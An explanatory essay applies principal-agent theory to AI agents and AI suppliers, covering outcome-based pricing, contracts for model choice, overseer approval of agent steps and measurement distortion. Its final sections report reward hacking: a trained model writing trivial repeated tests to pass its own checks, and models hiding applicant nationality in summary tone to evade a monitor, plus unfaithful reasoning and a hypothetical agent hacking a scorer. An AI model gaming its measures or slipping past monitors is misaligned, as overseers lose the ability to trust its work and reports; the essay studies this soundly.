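The usual way of training an AI system on rewards aims for the highest average score. A method that scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half is just as good as one that scores 0.5 every time. In the linear model, this corresponds to an agent with no risk aversion (*r* = 0). Noise can still slow training, but nobody has to give the system extra reward for accepting an uncertain score.

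The argument that behavior-based contracts protect a risk-averse agent is therefore weak if the agent is an AI system. An employer might hesitate to dock a programmer's pay because a server failed by chance, but a shop that rejects an AI agent's work for the same reason does not have to compensate the agent for any hardship.

The user bears the risk of a bad result. If an AI agent destroys a shop's customer records, the shop can't recover its losses from the agent, which owns nothing. Under Proposition 6, a shop that dislikes risk would pass some of it on by paying for results, but judging an AI agent by its results passes on none. The shop can buy insurance, make the supplier liable or insist on approving the dangerous step. It would choose approval to prevent the loss, especially an irreversible one, and not to save a risk premium.

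Limited liability carries over to training only in part. A person who cannot pay for failure ends up with extra income, like the programmer's $50. A training score costs the developer almost nothing to award, so this expense disappears, but the incentive to gamble remains. Suppose the developer scores a successful database move as 1 and any failure, harmless or disastrous, as 0. The bold method then averages 0.8 and the cautious one 0.7, so training will make the bold method more frequent.

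Unlike an employee, a model can't go bankrupt or turn down the job, so the developer can subtract as many points as it likes for destroying records. In this example, any penalty larger than 0.5 makes the cautious method score higher. But the penalty works only if the developer notices the destruction and the training tasks include situations where it can happen.

Some economists and computer scientists think it makes sense to treat AI agents as if they wanted money. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) suggest modeling an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They cite a decline in how well Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code performed on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level.

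This is better evidence about the company than about the model, because Anthropic chose the settings and pays for the computing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their assumption partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them, and that how AI agents respond to incentives depends on their training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats that response as something to measure, on the grounds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A promise to pay the supplier more will not change a run unless someone has built the system to respond to it.

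### Paying AI suppliers by results

Agency theory fits the companies that sell AI services more directly, and they make choices that customers cannot see.

Many AI suppliers charge per token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. This is close to paying a contractor by the hour when the contractor fills in the timesheet. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that it can reward a supplier for wordy answers, for overthinking simple problems and for secretly using a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) adds that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a supplier can earn more by reporting a division with more tokens than the model produced. Charging by the character removes that incentive.

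Flat subscriptions create the opposite problem, since a supplier that has already collected its fee saves money by doing less. Suppliers have therefore begun to offer outcome-based pricing, especially in customer service. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used such pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun offering it to some major customers for tasks such as handling support requests. The report relied on a single unnamed source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026).

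The supplier now bears the cost of failed attempts. Intercom, which sells customer service software, charged $0.99 for each request its AI agent resolved, although it expected each resolution to cost $1.21. It lost money at first, and its chief executive says that margins later reached the usual level for software.

A supplier can often bear this risk easily. Suppose a supplier charges $0.99 for each support request its AI agent resolves, and the agent has a 50% chance of resolving each of 10,000 requests, independently of the others. The supplier expects to collect $4,950, give or take about $50. Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less in contracts between firms than in contracts with individuals. For a supplier with many customers, the greater danger is a single cause that affects all requests at once, such as an update that makes the model worse.

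Outcome-based prices also depend on who decides what counts as an outcome. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* describes a scheme in which customers pay only when the system resolves a request, and a separate AI model run by Zendesk checks whether it did. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* compares suppliers' definitions. HubSpot charges if the customer does not take the case to a human within 72 hours, while Pegasystems charges after a case is closed. HubSpot's rule could count a customer who gives up as a success.

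It can also be hard to tell what caused a result. PYMNTS cites guidelines in which the payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales might come from a marketing campaign or the time of year. In the linear model, the supplier shares in this luck.

### Contracts for a supplier that can switch models

Researchers have used contract theory to study how a customer who sees only the output can get a supplier to use its better, more expensive model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes basing payment on measured quality. The measure might be whether code passes a test, or another language model's judgment of a piece of writing.

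Sreenivas and Larson consider a supplier that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens to spend. The customer pays the supplier a share of the output's value. Each additional token improves accuracy by less, until accuracy levels off at the model's ceiling. Each model has a minimum share, τ, below which the supplier has no incentive to spend tokens. If only one model is available, the customer's best offer is a share of √τ. For instance, if τ is 0.04, the customer should offer a share of 0.2, and the supplier will then reach 80% of the model's ceiling.

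In the linear model, a supplier that is indifferent to risk should keep the full value of the result. Here it keeps only a fifth because the customer can't charge a fee in advance, so any increase in the supplier's share reduces what the customer keeps. If the supplier has two AI models, it may switch from the cheaper one to the better one once its share reaches a certain level, and the customer may do best by offering exactly that share.

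Sreenivas and Larson used accuracy data from six pairs of openly available models to simulate a customer and a supplier that both learn by trial and error. The simulated customer and supplier settled on contracts and choices close to the ones the theory predicts, but the simulation assumes that the customer can measure quality accurately.

Paying for each success can lead a supplier to prefer a less reliable agent if customers are free to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a customer who stops after the first success and so pays only once. In its example, which uses results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents on standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. If attempts are independent, one success costs the supplier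 about 44 on average with Opus and 16 with Sonnet. The customer pays the same for either, so the supplier prefers Sonnet whatever the price.

Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails for a different reason. A customer who leaves after the first failure pays nothing, so the supplier has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues show that the cheapest contract that works no matter when the customer leaves ties payment to a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the results so far are under each model. The customer has to set aside more money if the better model costs much more or if the two models' results are hard to tell apart.

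Customers can also inspect some of the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). The length of an answer was a free but crude sign of which model had written it. Comparing the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo was a better test, but it cost money. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further, inspected the short answers, and paid $0.47 for each one that compared well. This left the customer 14% better off than under the best contract that did not adapt in this way.

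In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), Saig and colleagues show that a supplier's hidden choice of model stops being a problem if inspection is affordable and reveals which model the supplier used. This matches the linear model, where monitoring is worthwhile if *M* is low enough. They also find that the supplier's gains shrink as inspection improves. Since suppliers mostly set the prices for AI services, only large customers may be able to demand such contracts.

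Even a contract that gets the supplier to use its best model may leave the business that hires the AI agent with most of the possible losses. In Zendesk's scheme, when the agent fails to resolve a request, the supplier loses its fee and the money it spent on the attempt. If the agent wrongly refunds a customer $200, the fee at stake might be around a dollar. To avoid bearing the other $199, the business would have to negotiate supplier liability for it or make refund decisions itself.

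## When the principal does not know which action is right

A principal who sees everything an agent does may still be unable to judge whether it acted correctly. The principal's ability to judge depends on task programmability, which is how fully the principal can specify the right behavior in advance.

### Ouchi's table

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, compares two operations in the parts distribution division of a large company. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 employees, while the warehouses that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400 people. Ouchi attributes the difference to market prices. A purchasing agent could ask several manufacturers for a price, so a manager only had to check that the agent had bought cheaply. No market sets a price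 for packing a box, so foremen had to watch the workers and enforce rules. But the example doesn't show how much market prices reduced supervision, since moving parts takes more people than ordering them. Managers were a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (3 of 22) than of the warehouse staff (about 150 of 1,400).

Ouchi argues that an organization controlling work by measurement can measure only what people do or what they produce. Which of these is possible depends on how well the organization understands the work and how well it can measure the result.

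| | The principal knows the right conduct | The principal does not know the right conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is easy to measure** | Judge conduct or results (Apollo moon program) | Judge results (women's fashion boutique) |
| **The result is hard to measure** | Judge conduct (tin can factory) | Judge neither, and rely on shared values (research laboratory) |

In the tin can factory, engineers understand the process perfectly. If every worker and machine follows the right steps, the cans are certain to be good, and nobody has to inspect them. Cans are not hard to inspect, though, so the example shows that measuring the result can be unnecessary, not that it can be impossible.

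Nobody can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but a boutique owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. The owner can therefore judge a buyer without understanding how a good buyer thinks.

NASA could have overseen the Apollo program by its steps or by its result, since engineers could specify every step and could easily tell whether the capsule had returned. Ouchi says that an organization with this choice will prefer the cheaper method. Because one failure would have been prohibitively expensive, NASA had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step. A shop about to delete its only copy of its customer records is in a similar position, because a clear result would come too late to save them.

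### When neither can be measured

A research laboratory can't write rules that lead to discoveries, and the value of a discovery may take decades to become clear. It therefore hires people whose long training taught them to care about good research, and it encourages customs that reinforce those values, such as publishing in journals and attending professional meetings. Ouchi calls this "clan" control. Hospitals use it too, because teamwork makes it hard to measure each doctor's or nurse's contribution.

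Clan control can't cope with high turnover or a very mixed membership, because new people need time to absorb the group's values and the group needs time to get to know them. Ouchi describes lending societies among Chinese Americans and Japanese Americans that lent to new businesses that banks would have thought far too risky. Members knew a great deal about each other, and only people born into the community could join.

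Eisenhardt treats clan control as a case of low goal conflict, the condition in proposition 7. In *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, Ouchi (1980) likewise says that clans are efficient when goals conflict little and performance is hard to judge.

An AI agent that carries out open-ended research may also belong in this cell. A developer can train a model toward certain values, which loosely resembles training a doctor. But the shop or laboratory that uses the model did not take part in that training and has little history with it. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the effect is something like replacing the whole staff, and trust built up with the old version may not be justified for the new one.

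Ouchi also warns against using measures in this cell simply because they are available. A system based on unreliable measurements is likely to reward a narrow range of harmful behavior. For example, a laboratory that paid scientists by the number of papers could produce many papers but few discoveries.

### Pay in 54 stores

Propositions 8 and 9 turn the two sides of Ouchi's table into predictions about contracts. Under proposition 8, high task programmability favors a behavior-based contract, because a principal who knows what the agent should be doing can easily tell whether the agent is doing it. Eisenhardt contrasts a cashier, who usually earns an hourly wage, with a technology entrepreneur, who usually earns a share of the company. Under proposition 9, high outcome measurability favors an outcome-based contract. Results are harder to measure when the work takes a long time, involves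 several people working together, or produces something intangible.

The two propositions conflict in the case of the research laboratory, because low programmability favors paying for results and low measurability favors paying for conduct. Ouchi's table avoids this conflict by adding a third option.

Eisenhardt's *Control* (1985) tested these ideas on the pay of salespeople. She approached all 95 specialty stores in one suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area and received usable answers from 54. The stores sold goods such as clothes, cameras, toys and cheese, and had about eight employees on average. Salespeople earned a salary or an hourly wage in 33 of the stores, and at least 30% of their pay from commission in the other 21.

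She measured how programmable the selling job was by asking how much help customers received, how much effort they put into choosing, how long a sale took, and how long a new salesperson needed to learn the job. She treated selling as less programmable in stores that offered more service, because good service varies with the customer and the product. To measure how easily managers could watch their staff, she used the size of the store, the number of employees, and the number of salespeople per supervisor. For outcome uncertainty, she used the number of local competitors and the failure rates of stores selling the same kind of goods.

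Sales were about equally easy to count everywhere, so the "cost of measuring outcomes" meant the burden of running a commission scheme, which is heavier for a small company. Eisenhardt measured this burden by the number of stores in the chain and whether a family or a public corporation owned it.

The *F* statistic in the table is larger when a factor explains more of the difference between stores relative to chance variation.

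| Condition expected to favor a salary | *F* | Significance level |
|---|---|---|
| The selling job is more programmable | 27.8 | 1% |
| Managers can watch staff more easily | 6.1 | 5% |
| A commission scheme is more costly to run | 4.7 | 5% |
| The line of business is more uncertain | 3.6 | 10% |

All four factors were related to the type of pay in the predicted direction. Together they accounted for about half the variation in which kind of pay stores used (R² = 0.49). They correctly classified 45 of the 54 stores (83%), compared with 61% for guessing "salary" for every store. Adding the price of the goods and the proportion of men on the staff barely improved the predictions.

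Programmability was the strongest predictor and outcome uncertainty the weakest, which fits the risk model's poor record in the studies Prendergast collected. But the 83% is probably too high, because Eisenhardt appears to have tested the model on the stores she used to fit it. Stores may also pay commission where service matters because a salesperson's effort affects sales more there, rather than because managers can't describe good service. Every store could count its sales, so the study compared only the two cells in the top row of Ouchi's table. Shared values were hardly relevant because turnover among sales staff was high.

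Anderson (1985), in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, studied a business in which results were harder to attribute, using data from 13 manufacturers of electronic components in 159 U.S. sales districts. In each district, a manufacturer could sell through its own employees or through independent representatives, whom Eisenhardt classes as working under outcome-based contracts. According to Eisenhardt's review, the best predictor of this choice was how hard it was to measure results, judged by the amount of non-selling work and the number of team sales. Manufacturers were more likely to use their own employees when results were harder to measure.

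Anderson's result supports proposition 9, but it is not evidence for agency theory alone, because she based her study mainly on transaction cost analysis, a theory of when companies do work themselves instead of buying it from others.

### Canada and Armenia

Many risky jobs have more outcome pay than safer ones. Prendergast's explanation is that principals in uncertain settings often don't know what the agent should do. He gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The Canadian manager receives a salary with a small bonus, and the Armenian manager's pay depends on the project's profits. The risk model implies that the Canadian manager should have more performance pay, because results in Canada are easier to predict. But headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there and checks that the manager carries them out.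 In Armenia it doesn't know which decisions are right, so it leaves them to the manager and pays for results.

In Prendergast's model, an agent works on one of several activities and knows how much each would be worth. The principal knows only the average and spread of each activity's value. The agent also gets a small private benefit from one favorite activity. An agent paid only for effort would work on the favorite, so the principal does better to assign the activity that seems best. An agent paid for output will choose the activity that really is best, but measuring output costs more than monitoring effort.

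Suppose two activities look identical to the principal, and their true values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of σ. The better one is worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the average. If paying for output costs 10 more than watching effort, and the agent's private benefit is negligible, paying for output is worthwhile once σ exceeds about 17.7. With three activities, the best is worth about 0.85σ more than the average, so the threshold falls to about 11.8. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs are more likely to have outcome pay, because the principal has more ways to pick the wrong activity.

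When uncertainty is moderate, it can be best for the principal to rule out the least promising activities and let the agent choose among the rest, while still paying for effort. The agent can also help the principal choose. With three activities, the agent can name its own favorite and the one that is best for the principal, and the principal can pick one of the two at random. This removes the option that neither wants and doubles the threshold for paying for output, from 11.8 to 23.6.

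The threshold also rises if the agent tends to like what is good for the principal. With two activities, if their preferences match half the time in Prendergast's sense, the threshold doubles from 17.7 to 35.4. Partly shared preferences reduce the need to measure results, which is a weaker form of Ouchi's clan control.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" means different things in proposition 4 and in Prendergast's model. In proposition 4, it is luck that affects the result after the agent has acted, such as a random server failure, and it makes results a worse measure of conduct. In Prendergast's model, the principal does not know which activity is best but the agent does, which makes the principal's instructions worse. Armenia has more of both kinds of uncertainty, and they favor different contracts there, so propositions 4 and 8 can conflict even though both are sound.

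The evidence for Prendergast's explanation is incomplete. He cites eight studies of franchising, all of which found that chains were more likely to franchise outlets that were costly to monitor, for instance because they were far from headquarters. These findings support the claim that principals pay for results when monitoring is costly. The claim that uncertainty leads principals to give agents more discretion is harder to test, because researchers rarely observe how much discretion an agent has.

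Laboratory evidence suggests that principals do take luck into account when they set pay. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier, as the risk model predicts. Unexpectedly, agents produced substantially more in the noisy condition, despite the weaker incentives.

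Prendergast's argument also requires a measure of output that is reliable and no easier to distort in uncertain settings. He describes a surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates, which gives the surgeon a reason to avoid risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with appendectomies, but not with experimental surgery, where nobody is sure which patients a good surgeon would accept. If distortion grows quickly enough with uncertainty, the conclusion reverses and the principal should watch conduct in the most uncertain settings.

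### When should the principal prescribe the method?

Suppose a job is worth 1 if the agent uses the right method and 0 otherwise. The principal picks the right method with probability *p*, and the agent always knows which method is right. Checking whether the agent follows the principal's instructions is free. Paying for the outcome costs 0.25, which covers the measurement, any distortion it causes and any payment to the agent for bearing risk.

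| Chance that the principal picks the right method | Value if the principal prescribes | Value if the principal pays for the outcome | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Prescribe |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Pay for the outcome |

The choice also depends on how much more the agent knows than the principal, not on how difficult the task is. If the agent picks the right method with probability *q*, paying for the outcome yields *q* − 0.25, so it is better than prescribing the method only when *q* − *p* exceeds 0.25. An agent who is right 80% of the time should follow the instructions of a principal who is right 60% of the time, because the 0.2 difference is less than the extra 0.25 cost of paying for the outcome.

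With an AI agent, the 0.25 includes no payment for risk, so judging results may cost less than it would with an employee. But the cost must also include any damage the overseer discovers too late, which can be far larger.

### When watching makes the agent conform

In the example above, observing the agent doesn't change how it uses its own knowledge. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies experts who care how able the principal thinks they are. He distinguishes information about the consequence of an action from information about the action itself. When the principal can see the action, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what the principal expects an able expert to do. This makes decisions worse and makes it harder for the principal to tell able experts from the rest.

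Suppose a familiar method is right in 80% of cases and an unusual one in the other 20%. Half of all experts are able, meaning they always recognize the right method. The others recognize it 70% of the time, whichever method is right. No expert knows which group they belong to.

If every expert follows their own judgment, they choose the right method 85% of the time. But able experts recommend the unusual method in only 20% of cases, while the others, who make more mistakes, recommend it in 38%. A principal who sees only the recommendation will therefore think an expert who recommends the familiar method is 56% likely to be able, and one who recommends the unusual method 34% likely.

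When an expert's judgment favors the unusual method, that method is right 59% of the time, so the expert should recommend it. But an expert who wants to look competent will recommend the familiar one. If all experts do this, they are right only 80% of the time, and the principal learns nothing about which experts are competent because they all give the same advice.

If the principal sees only whether the method worked, the expert looks best by being right, so they will follow their own judgment. In this example, they will do the same if the principal also sees the recommendation. Prat finds more generally that transparency about actions and transparency about results complement each other.

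An agent may have a reason to mislead the principal even when the principal will see the result. Suppose able inspectors notice possible faults in a building, some of which turn out to be harmless, and poor inspectors never notice any. Reporting a fault then makes an inspector look able even if the fault turns out to be harmless, so poor inspectors have a reason to invent faults.

In Prat's model, seeing the agent's actions can hurt the principal only if the agent knows something the principal doesn't and cares about appearing able. Whether seeing them hurts also depends on how private information differs between able and less able agents, and Prat gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. The principal benefits only if it can commit to not looking, because an agent who suspects that the principal will check the actions later still has a reason to conform.

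Prat applied the result to fund management in a 2004 version of the paper. He found it consistent with evidence that mutual funds systematically outperform pension funds, which he linked to differences in what fund managers disclose. This evidence gives the result only modest support, since the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still learn to conform if developers train it on overseers' approvals. This training makes the agent more likely to take steps that overseers like, whether or not the overseers are right. An agent trained without approvals lacks this reason to conform, although overseers can still block its steps.

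### An overseer who knows less than the AI agent

Suppose an AI agent moving a shop's customer records to a new database proposes to switch off the database's automatic checks during the copying and run them all at the end. This can be a sensible way to copy many records quickly, but an overseer who doesn't know this may refuse because the proposal switches off a safeguard. Step-level approval limits the AI agent to methods that the overseer recognizes as good, just as the Canadian manager can use only methods that headquarters approves. An overseer who lacks expertise may also approve a bad step that looks ordinary. This can happen even when the overseer reads the proposal carefully, so it is a different problem from inattention.

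Suppose a job is worth 1 if the AI agent uses a sound method for a crucial step and 0 if it uses an unsound one. The agent proposes a sound method 95% of the time. If the overseer refuses the proposal, the agent uses a safe, familiar method worth 0.6 on average. An overseer working alone approves 80% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones, while an overseer with good assistance approves 95% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones.

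| Who approves the step | Average value of the job | Chance that an unsound step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.950 | 5.0% |
| Overseer alone | 0.895 | 1.5% |
| Overseer with good assistance | 0.958 | 0.5% |

The unassisted overseer lowers the average value of the work but prevents most unsound steps. In this case, approval is therefore worthwhile only if an unsound step also does damage greater than about 1.6 times the value of the job. Losing a shop's customer records could easily do that much damage, but a badly formatted report would not.

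If the AI agent improves and proposes a sound method 99% of the time, requiring the same overseer's approval is worthwhile only if the damage is at least about 11 times the value of the job, because most of the overseer's refusals would then block good work. As AI agents improve, requiring approval from someone with limited expertise therefore makes sense for fewer steps, but it can still make sense for the most dangerous ones.

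### Can the overseer become more competent?

The last row of the table suggests a reply to this argument. The gap in expertise is not fixed, and an overseer with enough help can improve the work even when unsound steps do no extra damage. The reply holds only if the available help is good enough.

Tools that let the overseer test a step before approving it are the most promising. The shop could have the AI agent rehearse the whole move on a spare copy of the records. The overseer could then check whether the rehearsal produced a complete database, without needing to know why the agent switches off the automatic checks. In terms of Ouchi's table, the rehearsal makes the result measurable before the shop commits to the real move. The real move could still differ from the rehearsal, for example if customers place orders while it is running.

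An AI agent's explanation can help the overseer recognize a good method that looks strange, but a mistaken agent can also win approval for a bad method by explaining it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had relied on. This is a reason for caution, because an overseer can't detect such omissions by reading the reasoning. An explanation is more useful if it contains a claim the overseer can check, such as "the old system rejects files larger than 2 GB".

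An AI assistant can review proposals that the overseer doesn't understand, but its reviews can be unreliable. In Jia and Mu's 2026 experiment, an AI judge's answers changed drastically with the wording of its instructions. The assistant also has to add information that the overseer lacks. If it independently caught 70% of the unsound steps that the overseer missed, the chance of an unsound step going ahead would fall from 1.5% to 0.45%. If it had the same blind spots as the overseer, the chance would stay at 1.5%. An assistant built on the same model as the AI agent may also accept the mistaken reasoning that led the agent to propose the step.

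These results don't show how much assistance improves overseers' decisions about which of an AI agent's steps to approve in ordinary work. An organization can measure this for its own overseers by asking an expert to judge a sample of proposed steps, then comparing how many of the sound and unsound ones the overseers approve with and without assistance.

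## How agents game measures of results and measures of conduct

Agents adapt to how a principal judges them. When a reward depends on a number or on an overseer's approval, the agent gains by raising the number or winning the approval, whether or not the work gets better. The linear model leaves this out because its measured output is everything the principal cares about apart from wages.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons reports that Kerr blamed this folly on a fascination with simple numerical standards and an overemphasis on highly visible behavior. A principal who switches from judging results to judging conduct can still commit the folly by rewarding whatever behavior is most visible.

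Gibbons describes later cases at Heinz and Sears. Heinz division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. Sears paid its car repair mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

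Payment by results can also work well. Output rose when a company that installs car windshields switched from salaries to piece rates. Gibbons notes that not all jobs are so narrow or easy to monitor.

### One measure for several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. It begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

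In the model, giving more attention to one task makes it harder to give attention to the others, so a reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor works carefully. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for both. A bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the contractor a reason to put all their attention into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

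The result depends on strong assumptions, especially that the contractor can switch attention freely between the two tasks. If the tasks support each other, for example if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, rewarding the measurable task becomes more attractive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also encourage a task by restricting the alternatives to it. An employer can let a salesperson on commission handle some personal business during working hours, because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage lacks that incentive and needs stricter rules. This offers another explanation of Anderson's finding that electronics manufacturers used their own sales staff where results were hard to measure, because employers can stop their own staff from selling other companies' products.

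The model also fits the fast-food industry. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a similar company-owned outlet usually has no explicit incentive pay. The franchisee benefits from the outlet's long-term value, so has a reason to look after it, whereas an employed manager on a large commission might neglect it. But Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why fixed wages are so common, so these patterns are not an independent test of their model.

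### Repairing the software or editing the tests

The economist George Baker shows in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective will generally fail to produce the best incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a measure by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is the problem in the linear model, and distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what the principal values.

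Suppose an agent repairs faulty software and its reward depends on how many tests the software passes. The agent can do real repair work, *a*₁, or edit the tests so that they pass, *a*₂. A unit of repair is worth 1 to the principal. A unit of test editing is worth −0.5, because it hides faults. The measure counts both as 1:

value = *a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂

measure = *a*₁ + *a*₂

An effort of *e* on either activity costs the agent *e*²/2. If the agent earns *b* for each unit of the measure, it puts an effort of *b* into each activity. The value to the principal is then 0.5*b*, and the two efforts together cost *b*². The combined surplus, 0.5*b* − *b*², reaches its maximum of only 0.0625 when *b* is 0.25. It falls to zero when *b* is 0.5 and to −0.5 at full strength, when *b* is 1, so the parties would then be better off with no work at all.

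A principal who could specify the agent's conduct would ask for one unit of repair and no test editing. That would produce a surplus of 0.5, eight times the largest surplus possible under the distorted measure.

Gibbons gives the general rule for this model. If the two activities are worth *f*₁ and *f*₂ to the principal and add *g*₁ and *g*₂ to the measure, the best reward strength is

*b** = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂)/(*g*₁² + *g*₂²)

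The table applies the rule to the software example, changing only how much the measure credits test editing.

| Credit for a unit of test editing | Best reward strength | Surplus at the best strength | Surplus at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

The first row also applies if the principal makes the test files read-only. The agent can then work under a full-strength reward without doing any harm. The restriction raises the surplus from 0.0625 to 0.5, more than any adjustment of the reward could achieve.

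A measure can be badly distorted and still correlate closely with what the principal wants. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, gives the example of a division's earnings and the company's share price. Both rise and fall with the economy, but paying managers for earnings still encourages them to ignore the long term. In the software example, easy repairs would raise both the number of passing tests and the software's real quality. A principal who found this correlation in past data might trust the tests, but the correlation wouldn't show what an agent would do once its reward depended on them. Gibbons concludes that whether a measure rewards the right actions matters more than whether it is noisy.

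### Reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a performance measure in a way its designer did not want. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced reward hacking in an experiment that resembles the software example. They trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten tests for each programming problem and then write code to solve it. Another AI model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

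The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at the programming problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behavior more frequent when it earns a high total score. After about 500 training steps, the model was exploiting the fact that it wrote its own tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different random starting points. The models' training scores were high, but their code did poorly on separate, better tests.

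Reward hacking could also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. Suppose an AI agent taking a test breaks into another company's computers to find out how the scorer works. In the multitask model, this is like editing the tests, since the agent's effort goes into the measure instead of the work. But some of the harm falls on outsiders, so the combined surplus of the principal and the agent would understate it.

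The advice to weaken the reward does not carry over directly to training. In the multitask model, a weak reward limits gaming because the agent weighs the reward against its effort. In training, multiplying every score by a quarter would leave the same behavior with the highest score. The closest equivalent is to penalize a model for departing from its original behavior, or to stop training early. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the size of this departure does not directly measure danger. The right penalty is also hard to set if the overseer can't detect the hacking.

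### Adding a measure of conduct

A second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues added a check on conduct. A model reviewed invented loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. It first summarized each application without the nationality, then decided whether to accept it, seeing only that summary. Another AI model checked the summary and deducted points for any reference to nationality.

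The researchers designed the data so that a model would score higher by using nationality. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time, while judging them by nationality always did, because the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

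Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded 0.4 while receiving almost no deductions for mentioning nationality. They had learned to signal it through the tone of the summary. In one example, the summary for a Welsh applicant mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant mentioned "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality made the models' scores fall sharply, which shows that nationality was causing the decisions.

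A developer who rewards a model for results and also checks its conduct gives it an incentive to find conduct that passes the check and still produces the rewarded result.

### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organization Ought, argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should avoid optimizing for results when possible.

One argument starts from the claim that developers can't write down what they want from an AI system over the long term. No measure captures an instruction such as "don't cause side effects that people would dislike if they understood them." Developers therefore use substitute measures that don't fully separate good work from work that only seems good. Baker's models describe this distortion, and the evidence for it is strong.

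They also expect a sufficiently capable system to eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work. The software example supports a weaker claim, that an agent puts more effort into gaming as gaming becomes easier or earns more credit. A principal can sometimes block it, for instance by making the tests read-only.

The argument also assumes that people can judge work without seeing its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was built to a well-understood plan with well-understood parts. But engineers understand such parts partly because they have seen similar ones succeed and fail, so their judgment of the process depends on earlier results.

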